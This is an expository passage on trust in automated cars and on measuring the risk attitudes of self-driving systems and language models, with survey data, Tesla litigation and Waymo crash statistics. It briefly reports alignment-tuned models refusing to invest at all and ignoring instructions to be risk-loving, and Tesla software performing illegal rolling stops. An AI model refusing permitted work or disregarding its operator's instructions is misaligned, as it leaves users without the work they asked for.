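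Applying any of this to carmakers is a stretch. The 33 hazards range from bicycles to asteroid impacts but don't include automated cars, and the question was about confidence in regulators, which may work differently from confidence in a manufacturer. Pauer and colleagues mention earlier studies of theirs in which trust in authorities, but not in industry, predicted how people who lacked control judged a risk. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. He also pointed out that most of the studies are surveys, which can't show whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. Someone may trust the makers of self-driving cars because they like the idea of such cars.

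Research on automation defines the role of the developer's reputation more precisely. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments in which people used an automated system and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. The part of learned trust that forms before she uses the system is called initial trust, and it comes partly from the reputation of the system and its maker.

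Initial trust can persist after people start using a system. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving system* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023) describes an earlier study by Merritt and Ilgen in which people worked with an automatic weapons detector. Those who trusted the detector more at first also trusted it more right after using it, and initial trust was associated with their decisions to use it.

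Reputation is attractive partly because it takes little effort to use. Lee and See distinguish analytic, analogical and affective routes to trust. A person might trust a car analytically, by reading its test results, analogically, by reasoning that it must be good because a good company made it, or affectively, because it feels right. *The primacy of corporate brand trust for new market entrants* reports two experiments, on different types of product, in which the company and the product were both new and shared a name. Information about the company affected people's initial trust more than information about the product did.

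### Judging imaginary cars by real brands

Cui and colleagues surveyed 206 Japanese drivers, half men and half women, in June 2020. They asked the drivers to imagine that nine real carmakers (three Japanese, four German, one American and one Swedish) were each selling a car that could drive itself on any road without supervision. Drivers rated each brand on statements such as "This brand will not let me down" and then rated its imaginary car, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

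Trust in the brand strongly predicted trust in the car, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65, so the two measures shared a little over 40% of their variance. The coefficient was somewhat higher for men (0.70) than for women (0.60), and age made no significant difference. Some of the association probably reflects people who give high marks to everything, since each person filled in both questionnaires in one sitting. Respondents also knew nothing about the car except its brand and the general definition of full automation, so they had little else to base an answer on.

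The differences between brands were more modest:

| Brand | Average trust in the brand | Average trust in its imaginary car |
|---|---|---|
| Brand 1 (Japan) | 4.75 | 3.91 |
| Brand 2 (Japan) | 4.48 | 3.74 |
| Brand 3 (Japan) | 3.72 | 3.36 |
| Brand 5 (Germany) | 3.70 | 3.28 |
| Brand 4 (United States) | 3.15 | 3.08 |

Trust in the best and worst brands in this group differs by 1.6 points, but trust in their imaginary cars differs by only about 0.8 points, and even the most trusted car falls just below the middle of the scale. Across all nine brands, Cui and colleagues report a partial η² of 0.206 for trust in the brand and 0.100 for trust in the car. Partial η² measures how much of the variation in a typical person's nine ratings comes from differences between brands that respondents agreed on. For the cars, this was about 10%, and the rest was individual opinion and noise.

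The questionnaire about the car had four items, one of which asked how far the driver could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment. The researchers dropped that item because their statistical model fitted poorly with it included. The 0.65 therefore links trust in a brand to faith in the car, its dependability and overall trust, but not to its predictability. This omission matters more for risk attitude than the headline result, because the dropped item came closest to asking whether people knew what the car would choose to do.

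*Two Routes to Trust Calibration* (Kraus, Forster and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment that introduced 519 people to a car that drives itself under some conditions and hands over to the driver when it can't continue. Participants read a one-page report of an invented function test, which showed either high or low reliability. The researchers also varied the car's brand, using six manufacturers grouped by reputation as below average, average or above average. Both the test report and the brand affected trust. People who enjoy effortful thinking relied on the report more than others did, as the researchers had expected from theories of persuasion.

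Not every experiment finds that brand reputation raises trust. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Forster and others in which a report of high reliability raised trust but brand reputation had no effect. The evidence for reliability information is therefore more consistent than the evidence for reputation, which offers some hope that people will listen to test results.

People also differ in what they expect from a brand. Celmer (2018), in *Performance Expectations of Branded Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 99 Americans to imagine riding in a driverless car as a pedestrian crossed in front of it. They ranked twelve brands by how safe they thought such a car would be for everyone on the road. BMW, Mercedes and Tesla had the best average ranks, and Mazda and Chrysler the worst. Opinions differed most about Tesla. It was ranked first by 37 of the 99, but its average rank was slightly worse than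 those of BMW and Mercedes, which far fewer people ranked first.

Celmer also asked respondents for their reasons. Of the 37 who ranked Tesla first, 15 called it advanced and innovative, and 12 thought it had been the first to succeed with this technology. Ten of the 13 who chose Mercedes mentioned quality or luxury, and 14 of the 15 who chose Volvo mentioned its reputation for safety. These are different reasons to expect a car to stop for a pedestrian, and only the Volvo answers are about safety.

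Luxury and innovation mattered less in Japan. In *Brand Perception and Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Brands in Japan* (2025), Akahoshi, Shintani and colleagues asked 51 people aged 18 to 30 which three of 25 brands they would trust to develop a self-driving car, and which three they would not. Three Japanese companies received about three-quarters of the votes for trustworthy brands. Respondents associated words like "honest" and "responsible" much more with brands they trusted, but there was very little difference for "cutting-edge" and no significant difference for "luxury".

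The two studies also disagree about familiarity. In about half of the votes for untrustworthy brands, the Japanese respondents said they weren't at all familiar with the company. In Celmer's survey, the brands people most associated with familiarity tended to rank as less safe. This may be because the lists differed. The Japanese list included start-ups that many respondents had probably never heard of, whereas every brand on Celmer's list was well known, and "familiar" may have suggested an ordinary car such as a Chevrolet. The samples are small, and Celmer's correlations rest on only twelve brands, so there isn't much point in reconciling the results further.

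Respondents seem to want better evidence than a developer's name. Celmer describes a 2013 study by Carlson and others in which people ranked 29 possible influences on their trust in an automated car. Statistics on the car's past performance came first, and the credibility of its engineers and research on its reliability were both in the top six. But the respondents also said they would trust a machine more if it came from Google than from a lesser-known company. A well-known name may be the nearest substitute when people have no statistics.

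### What a good name can tell a passenger

A developer's reputation is worth considering. A large company with a long record can probably afford more testing than a start-up, and it has more to lose from a lawsuit. Its past honesty matters too, because users depend on the developer for most of what they know about its software. In a second survey, Cui and colleagues asked 103 drivers for the words they associated with five of the brands. The drivers named almost as many words for Brand 3 as for the two most trusted brands, but nearly a quarter of those words concerned recent unethical events. Cui and colleagues think this may be why people trusted Brand 3 less. That reaction seems reasonable even if the misconduct had nothing to do with automation, because a company that has misled people about one product may do so about another.

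Reputation is much weaker evidence of a car's risk attitude. Teslas in "Chill" and "Mad Max" modes have the same maker, and Waymo made its cars bolder without changing its name. Even Volvo's reputation for safety, which seems the most relevant, comes largely from how well its cars protect people in a crash. An automated Volvo might wait when other cars would take a gap. But if its software counted only the harm to its own passengers, it could justify taking smaller gaps, because a strong body would make a collision less harmful to them, though not to pedestrians.

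A developer's reputation can also be linked indirectly to how its agent takes risks. Ouyang and colleagues found that alignment tuning makes language models more averse to risk, so a user who chooses an AI agent because its developer takes ethics seriously might get a more cautious agent than she expected. She could infer something from the reputation, but not how cautious the agent was or whether that much caution suited her task.

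Good engineering in one product is also weak evidence about another. In the second survey, many of the words people associated with the better-trusted brands were product names, including classic models with decades of history. Those cars may show that a company makes durable engines and checks its parts carefully, but writing software that judges gaps in traffic takes other skills, and another company may have written that software. Many Waymos are Jaguars, for example, but Jaguar didn't write the software that drives them. Companies can also design the same function differently. Celmer notes that Tesla's automatic parking took about three actions to start, while BMW's version made the driver confirm that she was liable for the result and then hold down a button throughout.

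Bayes's rule can be applied to a developer's statements as well as to crash-free miles. Suppose that 90% of the developers of cautious cars advertise that they put safety first, and that 80% of the developers of bold cars do the same. Seeing the advertisement multiplies the odds that a car is cautious by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises a probability of 50% to about 53%.

Suppose an outside laboratory has published tests in which the car refused every small gap. If 60% of cautious cars would have such a result and only 5% of bold ones would, the odds that the car is cautious go up twelvefold, and a belief of 50% becomes 92%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a pleasant slogan should count for almost nothing, even when it is sincere, because almost any developer would use it.

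### Tesla's names and settings in front of regulators and courts

Tesla has had to defend both how its cars drive and the names it gives their features. The 2022 recall over rolling stops bears most directly on risk attitude. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars running a test version of Full Self-Driving.

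Tesla described the behaviour in unusual detail in its recall report. If the driver had turned the feature on, the car could pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. It would do so only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, had enough visibility, and found that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told critics there had been no safety issue because the car went on only when it had a clear view and nobody was in the way. The company removed the feature with a software update.

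Those conditions reflected Tesla's judgment that, when all of them held, saving a few seconds was worth the remaining chance that the car had overlooked someone. The regulator wanted the car to stop, as the law required. The two could have agreed on the odds and still disagreed about whether the car should stop. A buyer could not have predicted this behaviour from Tesla's reputation for innovation. Tesla's notes on the "Assertive" profile were better evidence of the car's preferences, because they warned that it might perform rolling stops.

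The fatal-crash cases are mainly about competence and who was responsible. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) describes the best-known one. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

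McGee told the court that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Tesla said he alone was at fault because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

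The trial judge refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million. They argued, 快科技 reports, that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply Florida's legal limit.

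The name "Autopilot" was also at issue in another case. In February 2023 Genesis Mendoza's Model S was travelling at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on when it hit a fire engine on a California motorway. The fire engine was blocking the lane to protect the scene of an earlier crash. Mendoza died and his brother was seriously injured. Their lawyers argued that the name and Musk's public statements, including one that Autopilot might be better than a human driver, had misled consumers about what the system could do. In May 2025 the judge dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but let the misrepresentation claim go forward, and he found the name misleading. IT之家 reported in September 2026 that Tesla had then settled on confidential terms, so no jury heard the case.

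California's Department of Motor Vehicles had been pursuing a similar complaint since 2022. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing was deceptive. Tesla replied that no customer had reported a problem. The department threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state, but dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

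Tesla has done better against buyers who sued as a group over its self-driving promises. It argued that nothing proved they had all seen the statement at issue on its website, as Law360 reported in *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court has since broken up the class action, according to *Transpo Tracker*, another Law360 report. Whether buyers may sue together is a separate question from whether the statements were true. Still, Tesla's argument points to a gap in the evidence, because a judge can find a name misleading without anyone having measured how many drivers it misled, or by how much.

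Beyond the legal arguments, the cases are limited as evidence about Tesla because confidential settlements keep information from the public. IT之家 describes settling shortly before trial as Tesla's usual approach. The same report puts the total claims against the company over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving at up to $14.5 billion, which gives it a strong reason to prevent crashes. But courts make companies pay for injuries and almost never for making a passenger late. Liability may therefore make a developer more cautious than some of its customers want, though this effect may be weak where the law leaves most of the responsibility with the driver.

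### What evidence from a developer should count

A user who is deciding where to start can ask whether the developer has provided any of the following:

- A statement of what the system will and won't do, specific enough for someone to catch it breaking the rule. Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop meet this standard, whereas "drives confidently" doesn't. This is the best evidence about preferences short of testing the system.
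- The measured difference between its settings, such as the following distance in each driving profile.
- A crash record that covers the current software on roads like the user's, with the number of miles. This should change her belief about the system's safety, but hardly her belief about its preferences.
- Tests by someone whom the developer can't overrule. A developer's own tests count for less, but more than nothing if it publishes the method and the failures.
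- A written promise to pay for crashes that happen while the system is in charge. It is more convincing than an advertisement because it would cost the developer of a dangerous system far more than the developer of a safe one.
- A history of announcing changes in behaviour before users discover them on the road, and of correcting claims that turned out to be wrong. Evidence that the developer has misled people should make the user discount everything else that rests on its word.

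The fame of the brand, the quality of its other products and the name of the feature should move her very little.

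## Measuring how the system takes risks

Nobody can tell whether a passenger expects too much or too little caution from her car until someone measures how cautious the car is. An evaluator, such as a regulator, an insurer or a testing laboratory, is suited to this because, unlike a passenger, it can present the car with the same choice a hundred times and change one thing about it.

### The evaluator's procedure

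The same steps work for a car and for a language model, although the details differ a lot:

1. Choose situations like the ones the system will meet in use, each with a safer option and a riskier one that offers more.
2. Hold the information fixed. State the odds outright, or make sure the system can perceive everything that matters, so that a bold choice can't come from misjudging the danger. If that is impossible, record the system's own estimate of the danger next to each choice.
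3. Vary the odds and the stakes, one at a time. Include bad outcomes of differing severity, because a single kind of bad outcome can't separate risk attitude from trade-off weights.
4. Repeat each choice and record every response, including refusals. Language models in particular can answer the same question differently on different tries.
5. Fit a risk attitude. This means finding the utility function, or simply the threshold, that best reproduces the choices, and reporting the range of values that fit almost as well.
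6. Use the fitted attitude to predict choices the system has not made yet, then check them. Reword the same gamble, change the odds and move to another subject.

The last step is needed because almost any set of choices will yield a number by step 5, and that number is useful only if it predicts something. If a model is cautious with money and reckless with drones, it has no single risk attitude to report, and the evaluator needs a separate figure for each.

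### Following distance, time to collision and accepted gaps

Crashes are too rare to serve as the recorded choices, so people who evaluate cars use surrogate safety measures instead. Three common ones can be calculated from just the positions and speeds of the vehicles.

Following distance is easiest to compare in seconds, calculated by dividing the distance to the car in front by one's own speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), 30 metres behind another, has a following distance of 30/20 = 1.5 seconds. If the car in front suddenly brakes, and both cars can brake equally hard, the second car must start braking within 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision.

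Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It equals the distance between them divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 24 metres behind one that has slowed to 12 metres per second, the time to collision is 24/(20 − 12) = 3 seconds. When both cars travel at the same speed, it is infinite, so a car five metres behind another can look safe on this measure until the car in front brakes.

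When a car decides to turn across oncoming traffic, the accepted gap is the time left before that traffic arrives. If a van is 90 metres away and approaching at 15 metres per second, a car that turns left in front of it has accepted a gap of 90/15 = 6 seconds. If the turn takes 4 seconds, the car clears the lane with 2 seconds to spare. The evaluator also needs the gaps the car refused, because one accepted gap of 6 seconds shows only that the car's threshold, the shortest gap it will accept, was no higher than 6 seconds. A car that refuses every gap up to 5 seconds and accepts every gap of 6 seconds or more has a threshold between 5 and 6 seconds. In practice, a car usually refuses some gaps that are longer than others it accepts, so the evaluator fits a curve for how often it accepts gaps of each length and reports the gap it would accept half the time.

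These measures relate to the crash rate through a simple product:

crashes per mile = close calls per mile × chance that a close call becomes a crash

Suppose a fleet's time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds 20 times per 1,000 miles. If about one in 15,600 of these close calls ended in a crash, the fleet would have 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate found in the independent study of Waymo. Detecting a rise of a fifth in close calls would then take only about 9,300 miles, against the 145 million needed to detect the same rise in crashes. (It would take somewhat more if they came in clusters, as they would in heavy traffic.)

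The second factor in the product depends on how well the driver gets out of a close call, so a conversion rate estimated from human drivers may be badly wrong for an automated car. A software update can also change the rate.

Competence also affects what the first factor means. A person who takes one second to react travels 20 of the 30 metres in the first example before braking, which leaves 10. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels only 6 metres before braking, so it could follow 16 metres behind, or 0.8 seconds, and still have 10 metres left. Anyone who judged its risk attitude by its following distance would call it a tailgater, although in this respect it accepts no more danger than the person does. Accepted gaps also reflect both competence and risk attitude, as with the cars that hesitated at left turns.

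An evaluator with a test track or a simulator can partly separate how much weight a self-driving car gives to an outcome from how it allows for its own uncertainty. She can hold visibility and speeds constant and change what the car would hit, using a padded dummy in one run and an empty box in another. If the car recognises both correctly, a change in the gap it accepts reflects the weight it gives to the outcome. She can then keep the stakes constant and add fog to test how the car allows for uncertainty.

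### Crash records of a driverless fleet

Fleet crash records show whether all this adds up to safe driving. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, counted to the end of June 2026, come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a data page the company maintains, compares the crashes on them with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault:

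| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo built the human figures from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. It made no such allowance in the other two rows, which probably favours the human drivers.

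The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, carried out the independent study mentioned above, which covered 2021 to 2024. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 police-reportable crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, against 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, but the difference varied widely between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little, since Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. For San Francisco, Waymo's own page shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, but a gap that wide still shows how much the result depends on the choice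 of human comparison.

Comparing new robotaxis with old family cars could also make the robotaxis' driving look safer than it is. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that accounted for this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population as a whole. Compared with recent cars with driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

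The types of crash give some clues about how the cars drive. Waymo's page reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes (88 instead of 169). A car has much more control over how closely it follows other vehicles than over how closely they follow it, and the IIHS paper, *Rise of the machines*, counts the two kinds of rear-end crash separately. Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower.

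*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes across all US operators of driverless cars, which requires no mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them. The ratio for human drivers is one to one. Jang found no sign in the data of abrupt braking, which could produce such a ratio by causing others to run into the driverless car. Abrupt braking would also fit poorly with the IIHS finding that people rear-end Waymos less often than they rear-end each other.

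Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in the earlier left-turn examples, also made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Their share was between 23% and 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. We would expect a low share from cars that wait for long gaps, but also from cars that judge gaps well. This figure is less certain than the rear-end one because a language model classified the crashes from the operators' written accounts, and the official data offered no direct way to check this category.

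The IIHS and Jang comparisons both stop at 2024, before the reports that Waymo had made its cars more assertive. Waymo's own figures run later, and about 100 million of its 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. Waymo earlier put its reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91% and now puts it at 95%. The cars have become bolder without an obvious increase in serious injuries, but with only about three such crashes in the whole record, a modest increase would be undetectable. If the result holds up, the most likely explanation is that the cars became more competent as they became bolder, or that the bolder manoeuvres were never very dangerous.

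### A lottery for a language model

Holding the information fixed is much easier with a language model, because the evaluator can write down the odds. In their study of 50 models, Ouyang and colleagues used a standard lottery choice in which the model picks one of six gambles, each a coin toss between two payoffs. The safest pays 28 either way. The next pays 24 or 36, an average of 30, and the averages rise to 36 for the fifth gamble, which pays 12 or 60. The sixth pays 2 or 70, which adds risk without raising the average, so a model that always picks it probably likes risk.

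A fixed list like this can only sort models into six groups. An adaptive search chooses each question based on the last answer, so it gets closer to the point of indifference, where the two options are equally attractive. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, published in November 2026, applied this method to emergency management. The model plays an incident commander with limited rescue resources. One site has 40 trapped people and a 60% chance of rescue, so an attempt there saves 24 people on average. The other has N trapped people and a 40% chance of rescue, so the averages are equal when N is 60. The model divides seven priority points between the sites, and because seven is odd, it has to favour one.

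The search starts at N = 60 and puts the question 50 times. If the model favours the safer site on average, N doubles; if it favours the riskier one, N halves. Once the search has found one value on each side of the switch, it keeps testing the midpoint until the two bounds are no more than five people apart. Here is how it would go for an imaginary model:

| Step | People at the riskier site (N) | Average saved there | Site favoured | The switch lies between |
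|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 24.0 | Safer | 60 and above |
| 2 | 120 | 48.0 | Riskier | 60 and 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 36.0 | Riskier | 60 and 90 |
| 4 | 75 | 30.0 | Riskier | 60 and 75 |
| 5 | 68 | 27.2 | Safer | 68 and 75 |
| 6 | 72 | 28.8 | Safer | 72 and 75 |

The search stops there, after 300 questions, and reports the rounded midpoint, 74. This model chooses the riskier site only once it has 74 people, which means an average of 29.6 saved, compared with an average of 24 at the safer site.

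To turn that into a risk attitude, suppose the model values saving n people at n raised to the power a. Indifference then means 0.6 × 40ᵃ = 0.4 × 74ᵃ, which gives a ≈ 0.66. A risk-neutral model would have a = 1, and lower values mean more risk aversion. The fitted value can be tested on a new choice, between a 90% chance of saving 40 people at one site and a 45% chance of saving N at the other. This model should switch at about N = 114, whereas a risk-neutral one would switch at 80. If it switched at 85 instead, the evaluator would have to reject the formula. The November study couldn't make this check because it kept the odds at 60% and 40% throughout. As the study acknowledges, its results can't show whether a model gives less weight to each additional life or treats the stated probabilities as higher or lower than they are.

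They tested eight models between February and April 2026, in an earthquake, a wildfire and a chemical spill. They ran every search twice, once with the average number saved written into the question and once without it. The table gives the median switching point over the three disasters. The last column shows how often a model favoured the site with the lower average when the averages were not stated:

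| Model | Switching point, averages not stated | Switching point, averages stated | Choices with the lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 62 | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 66 | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 58 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 58 | 58 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4, Grok-4.1 Fast | 58 to 62 | 58 to 62 | 0% to 0.2% |

A risk-neutral model could end up at 58, 60 or 62 under these rules, so six of the eight models were close to neutral. The two Claude models leaned towards safety. The evidence for Sonnet is good, since it favoured the safer site at nearly every value tested between 60 and its switching point. Haiku's 80 is shaky, because resampling its answers gave anything from 62 to 80. Repeating the questions showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 22% came mostly from inconsistent answers to the same question rather than a taste for risk.

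Stating the averages changed the choices, although anyone could have calculated them from the question. At the values of N that both searches tested, Sonnet's share of choices with the lower average fell from about 29% to zero. Some of its apparent caution may have come from not calculating the averages. It may also have calculated them but given them more weight once they were stated. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to a user because only a model's preferences would persist once someone had calculated the averages for it.

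### Does the attitude hold elsewhere?

Ouyang and colleagues repeated their gambles with stakes 10 and 100 times as high. When models chose between a share fund and government bonds, their ranking from cautious to bold barely changed at 100 times the stakes. The original ranking explained 95% of the variation in the new one, compared with about half for the other two gambles. The researchers describe each model as having a "remarkably stable" risk persona, which fits the results of the investment task better than those of the others. Models from the same family sometimes differed sharply, and the researchers warn that an unannounced update could upset a firm's plans if they were built around one model's attitude to risk.

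The finding that alignment tuning makes models more cautious comes from an experiment with five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B). The researchers trained these further on fewer than 200 example conversations that contrasted harmless, helpful and honest answers with bad ones. A typical good answer declines to explain how to make a bomb. Afterwards some of the models refused to invest at all, and the caution persisted even when the researchers told them to be risk-loving. Heavily trained models also underestimated companies' investment when forecasting it from earnings calls.

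This effect is surprising because the examples were so few and none were chosen to teach anything about gambling. Perhaps a model that learns to turn down dangerous requests becomes more inclined to turn down anything with the word "risk" in it. The researchers tested the same models before and after this kind of training, so the experiment establishes that it can cause caution. But heavily trained models don't necessarily end up very cautious. The five models were available by early 2025, and most of the eight in the November 2026 study were close to neutral despite far more elaborate training by their developers.

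*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether a model takes similar risks in unrelated tasks. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among three assets. For each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve showing how decisions changed with rated danger. The curve's average height measures risk attitude, and misreading the danger should not by itself make a model look bolder.

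Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from most cautious to most aggressive: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the most aggressive of the six with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. It was also the least consistent within tasks, making its usual decision for a given level of danger 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% for Sonnet. Qwen3-Max's danger ratings for the same drone flight conditions varied widely, but its decisions followed from its ratings quite reliably. An evaluator who had recorded only the decisions might have wrongly concluded that its attitude to risk was erratic.

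Perfect agreement among five models is impressive, but the researchers got it by excluding a sixth after seeing its results. The drone task is also flawed because participants rated the danger after the flight. A reckless pilot that had hit several walls might rate the conditions as more dangerous because of its own flying. Still, the result fits the November study in one respect, since a Claude Sonnet model was more cautious than GPT-5.2 in both.

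Sun and colleagues also plotted the six models against the 100 people. The people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models all fell close to the human average. The researchers attribute this to training that averages over many people's feedback. That may be right, but six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people even if models varied as much as people do. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, so some of the human spread is probably noise.

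A second experiment measured a related quantity, how much risk-taking varies among copies of one model. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had 100 copies of Llama-3.3-70B play a foraging game in which both the rewards and the risk of a predator grew with distance. The copies ventured less far than the 764 people who had played it, and their fitted risk preferences varied a little over half as much (a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.33). This suggests that many copies of one model will vary less in their risk-taking than the same number of people would, but it can't confirm that different models resemble each other.

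### Human-like answers to a famous puzzle

Some researchers judge a model's risk attitude by whether it resembles a person's. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the average winnings (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, then ⅛ × $8), so the average is infinite. People nevertheless offer only a few dollars to play.

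At the more random of two settings, 26 of the 28 models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, named a finite price for the game. The median was $10, and the models seemed to agree with people. Then the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which cuts its average value to $21. The limited game can never pay more than the original, so nobody should offer more for it. Yet 26 of the 28 models now bid its full average value, and many of them must have offered about twice as much as before.

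The other variations produced similar oddities. With $10,000 to spend on 100 rounds, about half the models bid $100 a round, their entire budget. Most failed to raise their bids steadily when the researchers described them as a farm worker, then a nurse, then a computer manager. Asking the models to imagine being human increased the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but left 65% of the patterns unchanged.

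Huang and colleagues did not have people play these exact variations and relied on earlier research for what people would do, so the label "human-like" is approximate. It is also the less important standard for predicting a model. Bidding $21 for a game worth $21 on average is reasonable risk-neutral behaviour, but the same model bid $10 for the original game, so its first bid was almost no help in predicting its second. The original game is about 300 years old and models have surely been trained on many discussions of it, so the $10 may be a remembered answer. An evaluator should prefer gambles that nobody has written about.

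### From the lottery to the job

An operator can use lotteries to rank models under identical conditions and to identify a model whose choices depend on wording. Lotteries are also easy to repeat. Nearly all the searches in the November study took between 250 and 400 questions, so an operator could run one before and after every update and notice a change. These are good reasons to use lotteries, especially since newer models have already replaced many of those in the studies above.

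Predicting how much risk an agent will take at work is much harder. In a lottery, the odds are given, but a working agent has to estimate them, and a bad estimate can affect its choices more than any difference in its attitude to risk. The models in these experiments also had nothing at stake and could not look for more information before choosing, as a sensible agent often does.

An agent's instructions also affect how much risk it takes. The November study gave none beyond the question itself, but an operator will usually give an agent a role and some rules. Okada and colleagues gave their Llama agents short descriptions of a risk-averse or a risk-seeking character. On the scale of nine locations, the risk-averse agents ventured to 3.1 on average and the risk-seeking ones to 7.2. The predator caught the risk-averse agents in 15% of rounds and the risk-seeking ones in 58%. The difference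 between the two groups is far larger than the difference between the unprompted model and people. Ouyang and colleagues found that their specially trained models resisted such instructions, so an evaluator has to test the model with the instructions it will actually have.

The best test is therefore to simulate the agent's job. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a new supplier's $10,000 invoice offers a 2% discount for immediate payment. Checking the supplier first would reveal any fraud but lose the $200 discount. A risk-neutral agent should pay immediately if the chance of fraud is below 2%, while a cautious one should start checking at a lower chance. The evaluator can set up a dummy account, tell the agent the chance of fraud in each case, and vary it to find where the agent starts checking. She can then withhold the odds and let the agent estimate them from the invoices.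 If it now pays invoices that it would have checked when it knew the odds, it is underestimating the chance of fraud, and making it more risk-averse would be the wrong fix.

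## Measuring what people expect and how far off they are

After measuring how cautious a car is, an evaluator can find out whether its passengers know. She can't observe their expectations directly, but she can ask them afterwards how risky the ride felt, have them report their feelings continuously during it, count how often they take over driving, or pay them to predict what the car will do next. These methods can give very different answers about the same person.

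Suppose a self-driving car is about to turn left through a gap in the traffic. Just before it moves, the evaluator observes four passengers, each in an identical car:

| What the passenger thinks and feels | Comfort rating | Takes over? | Predicts the turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the car to turn and feels carsick | Low | No | Yes |
| Expects the car to turn and thinks the gap is dangerous | Low | Yes | Yes |
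| Expects the car to turn and doubts that it has detected the van | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Expects the car to wait | High | No | No |

Only the last passenger is wrong about what the car will do. She also gives the best rating and does not take over, so an evaluator who looked only at ratings and takeovers would think she needed the least help.

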